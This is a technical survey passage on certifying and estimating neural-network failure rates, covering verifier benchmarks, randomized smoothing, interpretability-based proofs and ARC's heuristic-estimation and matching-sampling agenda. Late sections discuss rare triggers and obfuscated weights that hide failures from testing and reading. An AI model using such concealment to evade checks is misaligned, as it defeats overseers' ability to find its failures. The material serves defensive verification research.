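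| Network | Weights | Inputs that each proof covers | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | All states within fixed limits | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Filters for chatbot questions | 4,000 | A box around the paraphrases of a sentence | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | A region of five flight measurements | 139 | 47 | 0 |
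| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Tiny changes to one image | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | Tiny changes to one image | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Changes to between one and all pixels of one image | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The first and third rows come closest to the guarantees people want from a controller, because their proofs cover whole regions of operating conditions. Some of the proofs about the aircraft networks originally took days, but in 2026 three verifiers settled all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds each.

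The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 has about 2,000 times as many weights as the vision transformers, but its properties concern single images, and verifiers had about 20 minutes for each on average. They had only 100 seconds for each transformer problem, and the designers of those problems had removed the images that a simple method could verify easily. Attention is also harder to bound than ReLU because it multiplies varying quantities together, and splitting into cases doesn't make it linear as it does ReLU.

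The proofs for the chatbot filters cover only a small classifier, whose input is 30 numbers that a separate language model computes from each sentence. Some points in the box may not correspond to any real sentence, so a refutation doesn't always reveal a practical failure.

Special training can make networks easier to verify, but it lowers their accuracy. Ladner and colleagues list a CIFAR-10 classifier trained for provable robustness to pixel changes of up to 2/255. It classifies 83.5% of test images correctly and is provably robust on 66.0%. For changes of up to 8/255, a network of the same design classifies 57.2% correctly and is provably robust on 35.5%. Across six such networks, α,β-CROWN still failed to solve 5% of 60,000 problems within 1,000 seconds each.

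Verifiers can have bugs too. In the main track, NeuralSAT gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN gave one. A tool called ACT, which came tenth, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, far more than the winner. The designers had filtered out images with known counterexamples, so a faulty tool that always answered "proved" would have got the same score, though ACT's results may be correct. The organizers want verifiers to eventually output proofs that a separate program can check. Rounding is another weak point, since Kaulen and colleagues found inputs that violated a property on one computer but not on another.

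None of these networks is close to the size of a modern chatbot. *BEAVER* (2025) verifies open language models with 4 to 70 billion weights, but it proves only a bound on the probability of a bad reply to a given prompt. Multiplying the model's probabilities for each token in a reply gives the reply's exact probability. BEAVER settles every sequence whose probability exceeds a chosen tolerance, and no method can do this with fewer runs of the model. If the settled replies have a total probability of 97%, including 1% for bad ones, the chance of a bad reply is certainly between 1% and 4%.

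This avoids the sampling error of testing thousands of random replies, but it doesn't cover other prompts. Long replies are also hard to cover. A reply of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a total probability of less than one in a billion, so most of the probability may be spread over replies that each fall below any practical tolerance.

### Randomized smoothing

Another way to certify large networks is to accept a small chance that the certificate is wrong. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) turns any classifier f into a new classifier g. For an input x, g returns the class that f is most likely to return when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every number in x.

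If f gives this class with probability at least p, where p is above 1/2, then g gives the same class to every input within a distance of

σΦ⁻¹(p)

from x. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard Gaussian stays below with probability p. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, it is about 2.33, so the certified radius is about 1.16.

The formula comes from the worst case, in which the region where f gives the right class has a flat edge. If 99% of the noisy copies of x fall inside that region, x is 2.33σ from the edge. Moving x straight toward the edge by that distance puts it on the edge, where the vote is tied. For any other region that contains 99% of the noisy copies, the share inside falls no faster as x moves, so g's answer can't change over a shorter distance.

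Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the certifier estimates it by sampling. If we fix a class in advance and f then gives that class to all of 300 noisy copies, the rule of three implies with 95% confidence that p is at least 0.99. The 95% refers only to the random noise that the certifier draws, with the network and the input x fixed. When the estimate of p is valid, the guarantee covers every input within the radius, including any an attacker chooses. Larger samples increase the radius slowly. If 30,000 copies agreed, the lower bound on p would rise to 0.9999, but the radius would rise only to 1.86.

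The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g, not to the original network f. The network f could be wrong in a region near x that contains 1% of the noisy samples without changing g's answer. If f were deployed on its own, an attacker who found that region could exploit it. Deploying g requires running f many times for each input, and f must also classify noisy inputs well.

On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of answers as correct and stable within a radius of 0.5. A change of that size could shift one color value of one pixel by half its range, or shift all 150,528 values of a typical ImageNet input by about a third of one brightness level out of 255 each. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes extensions to regions of other shapes and a series of negative results about the method.

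### Compact proofs from an explanation of the network

Smoothing treats the network as a black box, and bound propagation follows its arithmetic without using any understanding of the algorithm it has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether understanding a network's algorithm makes proofs about it shorter. Their proofs give a lower bound on accuracy over the whole input distribution, which is closer to a failure probability than a certificate around one image.

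They trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random seed, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer had one attention layer with a single head, internal vectors of 32 numbers, and no MLP layers. Average accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs was 99.92%.

The researchers then worked out how the models do this. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as it gives a number smaller by one, so the largest number dominates, and the head copies whatever it attends to into the output. The order of the numbers and a direct path that bypasses the head both have very little effect.

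Each proof has two parts. The first is a theorem that a program never returns a number above the model's true accuracy, whatever the model's weights. The second is a run of that program on one model's weights. The run makes up nearly all of the proof, so Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by counting the run's arithmetic operations. They wrote 102 such programs, including these.

| Proof strategy | Operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
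|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three distinct numbers | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Also group small numbers together and bound parts separately | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, without the averaging trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| The same as the third row, with cheaper bounds on attention and the direct path | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

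The second strategy relies on a property of attention that makes the model right on a full sequence if it is right on certain simpler sequences taken from it, each made up of the largest number, the last number and at most one other. The third uses the finding that attention rises steadily with the size of a number. For numbers well below the maximum, it assumes that the head copies the most harmful one, rather than checking each individually.

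The averaging trick addresses the same problem that arises when bounding x − x. Suppose we want the lowest value of −y + (y + z), where y is between 0 and 1 and z is between 0 and 0.1. The true minimum is 0, but minimizing the two terms separately gives −1, because the first is lowest at y = 1 and the second at y = 0. The trick moves the second term's average over z, which is y + 0.05, into the first term. The first term is then always 0.05 and the rest of the second is at least −0.05, so the lower bound is 0, matching the true minimum. In the table, the trick doubles the proved accuracy with almost no extra computation.

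Shorter proofs used more of the explanation and gave weaker bounds. Among proofs of the same kind and length, the bound was generally tighter for models that the explanation fitted better. The theorems worked on all 151 models, although the researchers had studied only one closely. They also tested the approach on another 604 models with sequences of other lengths.

These bounds are still weak as safety guarantees. A proved accuracy of 95.3% allows a failure rate of up to 4.7%, nearly 60 times the true rate of 0.08%. About 63 random tests without an error would support the same limit at 95% confidence. Unlike the tests, the proof gives certainty, but for a model this small, checking every input is feasible and gives the exact failure rate. Gross and colleagues also acknowledge that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights about the models.

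### The obstacle of unexplained noise

The main obstacle they identified is noise, the part of the weights that the explanation leaves out. In these models, the attention scores come from a product of four matrices, and one pattern in this product is about 620 times as strong as the next. Replacing the product with that pattern causes only a small error. But calculating the product takes time, so the researchers also tried simplifying each matrix separately. The proof then had to assume that the small parts left out of the four matrices combine in the most harmful way possible. The resulting bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy bound trivial.

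Interval arithmetic fails on random networks for a similar reason. A worst-case bound has to allow for errors adding up unless someone proves that they cancel. Gross and colleagues speculate that many networks have no short explanation of why errors don't build up across layers. If so, better interpretability alone would not produce compact proofs for deep networks.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) discusses the approach and two follow-up papers as ways to grade explanations of networks, on the view that a good explanation should give a tight bound from a short proof. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the approach to larger models, including GPT-2 with 124 million weights, and certifies that a prediction stays the same under small changes to the input's internal representation.

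These certificates are not full proofs, because they include a safety multiplier that the researchers checked only by experiment. Raising the multiplier from 1.5 to 2 eliminated the wrong certificates in 450 checks on 150 inputs, but it also reduced the share of predictions certified from 54% to 40% at one perturbation size. By the rule of three, finding no wrong certificates on 150 independent inputs can at best show that the rate of wrong certificates is below about 2%.

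As another way to handle the noise, Gross and colleagues propose replacing worst-case proofs with heuristic arguments about the typical case. Such an argument would treat the unexplained errors as independent unless there is a reason to think otherwise, so the errors would mostly cancel.

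## The case for estimating behaviour from the weights

Heuristic arguments produce a best guess instead of a certainty. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) hope to use them to estimate from the weights how often a network will fail, even when failures are too rare to show up in tests.

### Assuming independence until someone finds a connection

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) describes the basic rule. When we know nothing about how two quantities X and Y are related, we estimate the average of XY as the average of X times the average of Y.

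The main example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. Near one million, about one number in 13.8 is prime. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would hold for about one x in 191. But a prime x is odd, so x + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. Accounting for divisibility by 3, 5 and larger primes lowers that chance. Together, the known corrections raise the estimate by a factor of 1.32, to about one in 145.

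For x and x + 1, the same starting assumption also gives a one in 191 chance that both are prime. But one of the two numbers is always even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3.

Christiano and colleagues separate two kinds of uncertainty. One is chance, since a range that should contain one pair of twin primes on average may contain none or several. The other is that somebody may notice a connection that overturns the estimate, and the stated probability doesn't account for this possibility. For example, if we treat cubes as randomly scattered numbers, the equation a³ + b³ = c³ has a solution in positive whole numbers with probability 1, and we should expect about three solutions with a and b up to a million. The equation has no such solutions, because every large one would have to come from a smaller one through an algebraic identity, and there are no small ones.

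### Heuristic estimators

Christiano and colleagues define a heuristic estimator as a program that takes a quantity and any number of arguments about it, and always returns a best guess, whereas a proof checker takes a statement and a proof and only accepts or rejects the proof. They want the estimate of a sum to equal the sum of the estimates, and they want estimates to stay the same when someone repeats or reorders the arguments or adds irrelevant ones. The estimator must also never contradict a proof, so if one of the arguments proves that a quantity is at least zero, the estimate can't be negative, whatever the other arguments are.

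ARC gives an example of revising an estimate. A circuit receives three random bits a, b and c, and outputs 1 when "a and b" and "b and c" are both true. Each condition holds with probability 1/4, and multiplying the two probabilities gives a first estimate of 1/16. Then someone points out that b appears in both conditions. The circuit outputs 1 exactly when all three bits are 1, so the estimate rises to 1/8.

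In 2022, Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all the properties they wanted. One they built often gave probabilities below 0 or above 1. There was little earlier work, and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) names a 2012 blog post by the mathematician Terence Tao as perhaps the closest example.

Even a perfect estimator's estimates would sometimes become less accurate after a valid argument. Suppose A, B and C are each 1 or −1, and we estimate their sum as 0. A proof that A = 1 moves the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the error grows from 1 to 2. Anyone who picks true arguments to mislead can usually succeed, so it matters who supplies the arguments.

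### Why the deductive estimate divides by the whole range

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a staff member's personal account from 2026, uses the Liouville function λ to contrast deduction with sampling. λ(i) is 1 if i has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three prime factors, so λ(12) = −1. The task is to estimate the average of λ over all whole numbers from 1 to 2³⁰, about a billion.

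Suppose we check 100 random numbers and find 44 values of 1 and 56 of −1, which add up to −12. The sampling estimate is −12/100, or −0.12.

For the deductive estimate, we assume that 1 and −1 are equally common and that the values at different numbers are unrelated, so we guess 0 for every unchecked number. Checking a number replaces its guess with a known value and doesn't change the other guesses. After 100 checks, the known values add up to −12 and the guesses for the other billion numbers still add up to 0. The estimated average over the whole range is therefore −12/2³⁰, or about −0.00000001. Dividing by 100 instead would mean assuming that the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones.

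If the values behave like coin flips, their sum is typically about √(2³⁰), or 32,768, so their average differs from the deductive estimate of zero by about 0.00003. Estimating the average from 100 samples gives a typical error of 0.1, and sampling would need about a billion checks to match the deductive estimate. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the primes are distributed, supports the estimate of zero because it implies that the sum grows hardly faster than the square root of the range. It doesn't imply that the values are independent, as the account says it would, because it doesn't rule out every relation between individual values.

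Deductive estimates are poor when their starting assumption is wrong. If a function always returns 1, sampling 100 outputs gives the correct estimate, 1, but the deductive estimate is 100/2³⁰ until someone supplies an argument for why the output is always 1. Christiano and colleagues concede that 1,000 matching test results are more convincing than a heuristic estimate, because the estimate may have overlooked a consideration. They value deduction because it shows why a result holds and can estimate probabilities too small to measure by sampling. Distinguishing a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹² would take about 2²⁵⁶ samples.

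### A failure that needs three conditions

In ARC's example of a rare failure, a detector flags an output as catastrophic only when three conditions all hold, each of which holds on one input in a million. If examining the network and the detector shows that the conditions are independent, the failure probability is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Finding a single failure by plain sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs.

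ARC says that with this understanding about three million runs are enough, a million for each condition. This is optimistic, because each condition occurs only once on average in a million runs. About three quarters of the time, at least one condition never occurs, and the estimated product is zero. A hundred million runs, used for all three conditions at once, would measure each probability to within about 10% and the product to within about 17%. Sampling the failure directly would still take ten billion times as many runs.

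The result depends heavily on the independence assumption.

| Relation between the conditions | Probability that all three hold |
|---|---|
| Independent | 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Two always occur together, the third is independent | 10⁻¹² |
| A trigger on one input in a billion causes all three | about 10⁻⁹ |
| All three always occur together | 10⁻⁶ |
| One rules out another | 0 |

The trigger is the most worrying case because it is hard to notice. It accounts for a thousandth of the occurrences of each condition, and the correlation between any two conditions is 0.001, yet it raises the failure probability a billionfold. A test of a hundred million runs would have a 90% chance of missing it. If someone finds the trigger by reading the weights, the estimator can add its probability and treat the conditions as independent on all other inputs.

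Christiano and colleagues describe a physical system with the same problem. Fifteen balls start on the left half of a frictionless pool table, moving in random directions. If we treat the balls as independent, their tendency to be on the left vanishes exponentially fast with time t. But this leaves out the case where all the balls happen to move almost straight up and down the table and so stay on the left. The probability of this case shrinks only as 1/t¹⁵, so after a long time it accounts for most of the remaining tendency.

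### The matching sampling principle

ARC now measures its methods against plain sampling. In *Competing with sampling*, it proposes that every network design has an estimator that does at least as well. The estimator receives the weights, a tolerance ε, and a piece of advice that describes the network's structure. The advice can be at most about as long as the list of weights. In the first version of this matching sampling principle, the estimator must meet three conditions for every setting of the weights:

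- Its running time is at most proportional to 1/ε² runs of the network.
- Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output over random inputs.
- It is mechanistic, meaning that it deduces the answer from the network's structure.

With ε = 0.01, the estimator can take as long as about 10,000 runs of the network, and its error can be at most 1% of the output's standard deviation. Averaging the output over 10,000 random inputs gives the same typical error.

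This seems possible because a deviation too large to be chance should have a cause. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, while a simple heuristic argument predicts 50%. About 10,000 samples would be enough to detect the difference. One possible cause is that parts of the circuit share inputs, which the advice can identify. Another is that the output depends only on the first ten bits, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations happen to give a 1. The advice can then list those bits, and the estimator can check the combinations.

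This second case also shows why ARC aims only to match sampling in general. If the estimator has time for only 512 runs, it can check half of the combinations and guess 50% for the rest. Its typical error is then 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 512 random samples. Better understanding would not reduce the error much further, because the remaining outputs have no pattern. ARC expects much larger gains for trained networks, which have far more structure.

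An estimator needs these larger gains to be useful for rare failures. A failure with probability p has a variance of about p, so the principle allows an error of √(p/N) for an estimator that takes as long as N runs. When p is below 1/N, a program that always outputs zero is accurate enough. An estimator could therefore match sampling on every network and still give no information about a one-in-a-billion failure. ARC hopes that an estimator which matches sampling by deduction in the worst case will beat it by a wide margin on highly structured networks.

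### Advice that contains the answer

ARC points out a flaw in the first version. The advice could simply state the network's average output, and the estimator could copy it. This would satisfy the time and error conditions without describing any structure.

ARC's repair splits the input into a context c and a remainder x. For a chatbot, c might be the conversation so far and x the random numbers behind each word choice. The advice must be fixed before c is drawn at random, and the estimator must then estimate the average output over x for that context. If c has 100 bits, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible contexts, and advice no longer than the weights can't list an answer for each, but a description of how the network works could cover all of them.

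The error condition is now averaged over contexts, so the mean squared error must be at most ε² times the mean variance. ARC can't require accuracy for every context c, because c might encode an arbitrary program. The advice is written before c is known, so it couldn't include an explanation of how that program works.

### Building the explanation during training

Even if the repaired principle is true and good advice exists, finding it might take too long to be practical. ARC therefore proposes another version, called "train and explain", in which a second program builds the advice while the network trains.

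Training starts from a random seed s and produces the weights. The explaining program receives the same seed, so it can follow every step of training, and it outputs the advice. It may take at most a constant multiple of the training time. If it took as long as training, the total computing time would double, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe. The estimator's error, averaged over both contexts and seeds, now has to match that of sampling.

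The 2026 account illustrates the idea with AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the training program and the random seed determine all of its weights, so together they form a very short but complete description of the network. But using that description means repeating all of the training. The account suggests that useful advice might be a series of descriptions, each longer than the last but faster to run.

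### Why such explanations might always exist

ARC expects good advice to exist because of the mathematician Timothy Gowers's view that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π turned out to be 3s, for example, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation, even if it fell short of a proof. A trained network's low loss would also be an outrageous coincidence if its weights were random.

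The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* gives a formal version for reversible circuits, which map strings of 3n bits to strings of 3n bits so that every input has its own output. A circuit has the surprising property if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. For n = 10, there are 2²⁰ such inputs, and each has a one in 1,024 chance of producing an output that ends in ten zeros. We would expect 1,024 of them to do so, and the chance that none does is about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits, such as one that flips every bit, have the property for an obvious reason.

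The conjecture is that there is a fast checking program that accepts any circuit with the property when given some short advice for that circuit, but rejects 99% of random circuits whatever advice it is given.

If the program had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Roughly, NP = coNP means that whenever a logic puzzle has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none. ARC's researchers, like most complexity theorists, believe this is false. The program's task is much easier in the 99% version, because it can accept circuits that merely look unusual.

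The computational no-coincidence conjecture may still be false. In the comments on *A computational no-coincidence principle*, one of the researchers writes that many theoretical computer scientists think so. ARC proved a similar principle for counting triangles in random graphs, but concluded that this setting was too simple to be informative. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, with one plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself, which gives skeptics more ways to refute it. ARC's confidence in its whole agenda rests partly on the conjecture, and a refutation might lead ARC to change direction.

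### Wide random networks as a baseline

To call a network's behaviour a coincidence, we need to know what a network without structure would do. Dunbar and Aaronson propose very wide random networks with zero-average activation functions as this baseline. Random deep ReLU networks would be a poor choice, because it would be no surprise if their outputs had the same sign for every input.

They also state a version of the conjecture for tanh networks with n inputs, n outputs, hidden layers of width n and a depth proportional to log n. The surprising property is that none of the 2ⁿ inputs made up of 1s and −1s produces an output with all n numbers negative. As before, a fast program must accept every network with the property when given suitable advice, and reject 99% of random networks whatever the advice.

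As written, the property isn't rare enough. Each input gives an all-negative output with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so we expect one such output per network across the 2ⁿ inputs. If the outputs are independent, about 37% of random networks have none, and no program can accept all of these and still reject 99% of random networks. Checking only half of each output's coordinates would fix this. With n = 20, we would then expect 1,024 outputs to be negative in every checked coordinate, and the chance of none, still assuming independence, would be about e⁻¹⁰²⁴.

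Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their conjecture is true. They note that reversible circuits have an advantage as a baseline. Other researchers have proved that the dependence between a random circuit's outputs is exponentially small, but Dunbar and Aaronson show only that the dependence between a network's outputs shrinks polynomially with width.

### "Mechanistic" has no formal definition

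The matching sampling principle depends mainly on the word "mechanistic", because sampling itself meets the conditions on time and error. ARC has no formal definition of the word. The 2026 account's working rule is that a mechanistic method must not assume, for any object, that its unobserved behavior resembles its observed behavior. The rule applies to a single neuron as much as to the whole network.

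A ban on random numbers wouldn't capture the same idea. Christiano and colleagues point out that a program could test a network at fixed inputs that merely look random, which would reveal no more about the network's structure than ordinary sampling does. Conversely, the deductive estimate for the Liouville function may involve checking randomly chosen numbers, as long as those checks aren't used to draw conclusions about the rest.

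ARC replies that its researchers have strong enough opinions about what counts as "mechanistic" to guide their work. Relying on those opinions is reasonable when judging particular algorithms, since anyone can measure the algorithms' speed and accuracy or prove theorems about them. But nobody can prove or refute the general principle until someone defines "mechanistic".

### The estimator can't check its advice

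The principle does not require the estimator to confirm that its advice is true. ARC argues that this is acceptable when a program builds the advice during training, because the accuracy condition covers that program and the estimator together. If the program often produced false advice that significantly affected the estimates, the average error would be too large to meet the condition.

Checking the advice might also be impossible in some cases. Suppose training tries many random settings of the weights and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by chance. The explaining program can detect this during training and record it in the advice, but the finished weights contain no short evidence for it. According to ARC, an estimator that verified its advice would take longer by a factor of the length of the weights, which could mean a billion times as long for a network with a billion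 weights.

Under the reply, a developer has to trust the program that writes the advice instead of the advice itself. The developer could rely on that program if someone had proved that it meets the accuracy condition. Advice from an outside party would come with no such proof, and even true arguments can mislead when someone selects them to do so.

### Obfuscated weights

According to the 2026 account, most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This technique scrambles a program so that an efficient observer can learn from the code only what the program does on the inputs they try. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, reading them would be useless. Sampling would work as well as before, though it would still miss rare failures.

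Christiano and colleagues sketch why deduction fails here. No efficient algorithm can distinguish a scrambled circuit that always outputs 1 from one that outputs 0 on a single secret input. An easily checked proof that the first circuit always outputs 1 would distinguish them, so no efficient algorithm can find such a proof. The same reasoning limits verifiers when hidden behaviour is undetectable.

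ARC's answer is to monitor the network throughout training. Scrambled structure must have started out unscrambled, so the explaining program would record each new piece of structure as training adds it to the weights. ARC also argues that monitoring is necessary for methods that can withstand an adversary, because extracting everything from a finished network looks infeasible.

This answer helps developers who monitor their own training runs, but not someone who downloads a finished network from a stranger. It also depends on an explaining program that doesn't yet exist for realistic networks. According to the account, ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind, and continued failure "will be a huge red flag."

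A former ARC researcher raises a related difficulty in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. Advice of limited length can't describe everything about a network, so the method needs a way to choose which parts of the network's behavior most need explaining. The researcher considers this choice crucial and extremely hard. A later reply says that the plan has become more concrete. It now uses a family of estimators, each with its own computing budget, and no longer seems to need such a choice. *Returning to ARC*, by the organization's new executive director, calls the agenda "an ambitious bet".

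### What accuracy the principle would guarantee

If ARC succeeded with the train-and-explain version, the guarantee would limit the squared error, averaged over training seeds and contexts. Suppose a failure happens with probability about 0.001 in typical runs and contexts, and the estimator gets as much time as a million runs take. The typical error would then be at most about 0.00003. The error could exceed ten times that, or about 0.0003, in at most 1% of combinations of seed and context.

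A developer usually trains a large network once and deploys it. The guarantee would treat that network as a random draw from all those the same training could have produced, so it could be among the 1% that the guarantee doesn't cover. For a failure probability of one in a million, the same calculation allows a typical error as large as the probability. A useful guarantee about rare failures would therefore need an estimator proved to have a much smaller error than sampling.

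The guarantee also assumes a known distribution of inputs, and nobody can deduce from a network's weights what its users will ask. ARC accepts sampling for this part, on the grounds that training may have shaped the network to look good to its developers, while no similar process has shaped users' questions to deceive anyone. Deduction can still extract more from the samples than counting failures does. Suppose inputs follow a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean, and the network fails on every input above 4. If the true mean is 0, the failure probability is about 0.00003, and 10,000 sampled inputs will probably include no failures. But those samples determine the mean to within about 0.01, and therefore the failure probability to within about 4%. This estimate depends on the inputs being Gaussian far from the mean, where there are hardly any samples to check that assumption.

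Several of these difficulties disappear when the weights are random, because there is no training to follow and no advice to find. The clearest support for the principle so far also comes from this case, through the cumulant propagation method of Wu and colleagues.

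## Estimators tested on networks with random weights

Cumulant propagation carries a summary of the activations' distribution through a network layer by layer, instead of running individual inputs through it. Christiano and colleagues introduced the method in 2022 for arithmetic circuits. In May 2026, Wu and colleagues published a version that beats sampling on wide random networks. A public contest then tested such methods on deeper networks.

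### Two ways for a simple estimate to fail

Suppose z₁ and z₂ are standard Gaussians and we want the average of

ReLU(ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂)).

A simple method tracks only means and variances, and treats each ReLU's input as Gaussian. ReLU(z₁) has mean 1/√(2π), about 0.399, and mean square 1/2, so its variance is 0.5 − 0.159 = 0.341. If the two terms are independent, their difference has mean 0, variance 0.682 and standard deviation 0.826. Applying ReLU to a Gaussian with mean 0 gives a mean of 0.399 times the Gaussian's standard deviation, so the estimated mean is 0.329.

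If z₁ and z₂ are independent, the correct answer is 0.282. The estimate is 17% too high because the difference isn't Gaussian. The difference is exactly zero a quarter of the time, when both inputs are negative.

If z₁ and z₂ are always equal, their difference is always zero, and so is the average output. The estimate is wrong in this case because it leaves out their correlation. Tracking the covariance removes the error, since the variance of the difference becomes 0.341 + 0.341 − 2 × 0.341 = 0.

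Correcting for non-Gaussian shape requires higher-order cumulants. The first-order cumulants of a set of quantities are their means, the second-order ones are their covariances, and all higher ones are zero for a Gaussian. In the independent case, the difference has a fourth cumulant of 0.559. Including it lowers the estimate to 0.313, which removes only about a third of the error.

The correction works much better in a wide layer, where each pre-activation is a sum over hundreds of neurons and is already close to Gaussian. If we add up 128 independent differences like this one and divide by √128 to keep the variance the same, even the simple estimate is only about 0.04% too high.

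### How cumulant propagation works

The user picks a maximum order K of cumulants to track. The estimator starts from the cumulants of the input distribution. For standard Gaussian inputs, the means are zero, the covariance matrix is the identity, and all higher-order cumulants are zero. The estimator then alternates between two steps until it reaches the output, where it returns the means.

The matrix multiplication step is exact. A layer with weight matrix W turns the mean vector m into Wm and the covariance matrix C into WCWᵀ. For a network of width n, the estimator multiplies the n × n × n array of third-order cumulants by W along each of its three axes.

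The nonlinear step needs an approximation. Wu and colleagues write the activation function as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated with one another when their input is Gaussian. For a standard Gaussian z,

ReLU(z) = 0.399 + 0.5z + 0.199(z² − 1) − 0.017(z⁴ − 6z² + 3) + …

Every polynomial after the constant averages zero, so the mean is 0.399. If z still has mean 0 and variance 1 but its fourth cumulant is κ, the polynomial z⁴ − 6z² + 3 averages κ, and the mean becomes about 0.399 − 0.017κ. The correction from 0.329 to 0.313 in the example comes from this term.

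Covariances follow in a similar way. If two pre-activations are standard Gaussians with correlation c, their covariance after ReLU is

c/4 + 0.080c² + 0.007c⁴ + …

At a width of 256, c is typically about 1/16 for two different neurons, and keeping only the first term loses 2% of the covariance. This fraction shrinks as the network widens, so the estimator can safely drop the later terms.

But the same formula also gives the variance of a single neuron, because a neuron has a correlation of 1 with itself. The first term of the formula is then 0.25, while the true variance is 0.341. Keeping only the first term therefore underestimates the variance by 27% at any width, and the error carries over into the next layer.

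Wu and colleagues fix this with what they call power cumulants. They expand powers of the activation function as well as the function itself, which lets them calculate quantities that involve the same neuron more than once. For example, the average of ReLU(z)² is exactly 1/2, and subtracting the squared mean of ReLU(z) gives the correct variance of 0.341.

When K is odd, the estimators also track a single number that summarizes order K + 1. For K = 1, this number is the sum of the neurons' variances. Each squared weight in the next layer averages 2/n, so every pre-activation in that layer has a variance of roughly 2/n times this sum.

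The method needs both adjustments. When Wu and colleagues removed them, the error stopped falling as the networks got wider, and the method no longer performed as well as sampling. With the adjustments, the squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ once n is large.

### The theorems and their assumptions

Wu and colleagues prove two theorems about MLPs of width n with a fixed number of hidden layers, independent Gaussian weights of variance 2/n, and standard Gaussian inputs. The activation functions must be polynomials, which excludes ReLU, although the researchers believe more work would extend the proofs to it. The tolerance ε may shrink as n grows, but no faster than some power of 1/n.

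Under these conditions, Theorem 5.1 gives an estimator that runs in time of order n²/ε² and whose squared error, averaged over the random weights, is at most of order ε². Sampling takes time of the same order, because it needs 1/ε² runs of the network and each run takes about n² operations. Theorem 5.2 shows that when ε² is at most of order 1/n², the time falls to order n/ε², which is n times faster than sampling.

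The speedup comes from storing the higher-order cumulants as combinations of smaller arrays, which saves a factor of n at third order and above. The comparison of accuracy and compute below ignores constants and depth.

| Maximum order K | Squared error | Cost, in runs of the network | Runs that sampling needs for the same error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/n | 1 | n |
| 2 | 1/n² | n | n² |
| 3 | 1/n³ | n | n³ |
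| 4 | 1/n⁴ | n² | n⁴ |

At a width of 256, second-order propagation would take about as much computation as 256 runs and be as accurate as 65,536 runs. The theorems guarantee a smaller advantage because they cover every tolerance, and someone who needs slightly more accuracy than order K provides has to do the computation for order K + 1.

Random networks may be an unusually favorable case. The Alignment Research Center had conjectured that a mechanistic estimator can always beat sampling by at least a logarithmic factor. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, December 2026) reported a counterexample that an internal OpenAI model had found. The counterexample doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, which requires only that a mechanistic estimator match sampling.

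### Gains that shrink with depth

The theorems give no constants, so Wu and colleagues measured the error of their estimators on ReLU networks up to 256 neurons wide, with five random draws of the weights per setting. They calculated the true averages from 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) runs.

At a width of 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. Quasi-Monte Carlo, a form of sampling that spreads its points more evenly, improved on plain sampling by at most a factor of about 10. Networks with tanh or GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, gave similar results.

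Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers. If the error grows at that rate and K is 4, doubling the depth multiplies the error by 16. Doubling the depth also quadruples the computation needed for the faster version, but only doubles the computation needed for sampling. Each doubling would therefore reduce the advantage over sampling by a factor of 32.

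Increasing K can also make the estimate worse in narrow networks. Wu and colleagues don't know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling in very deep networks, or in networks of fixed width as the tolerance shrinks toward zero.

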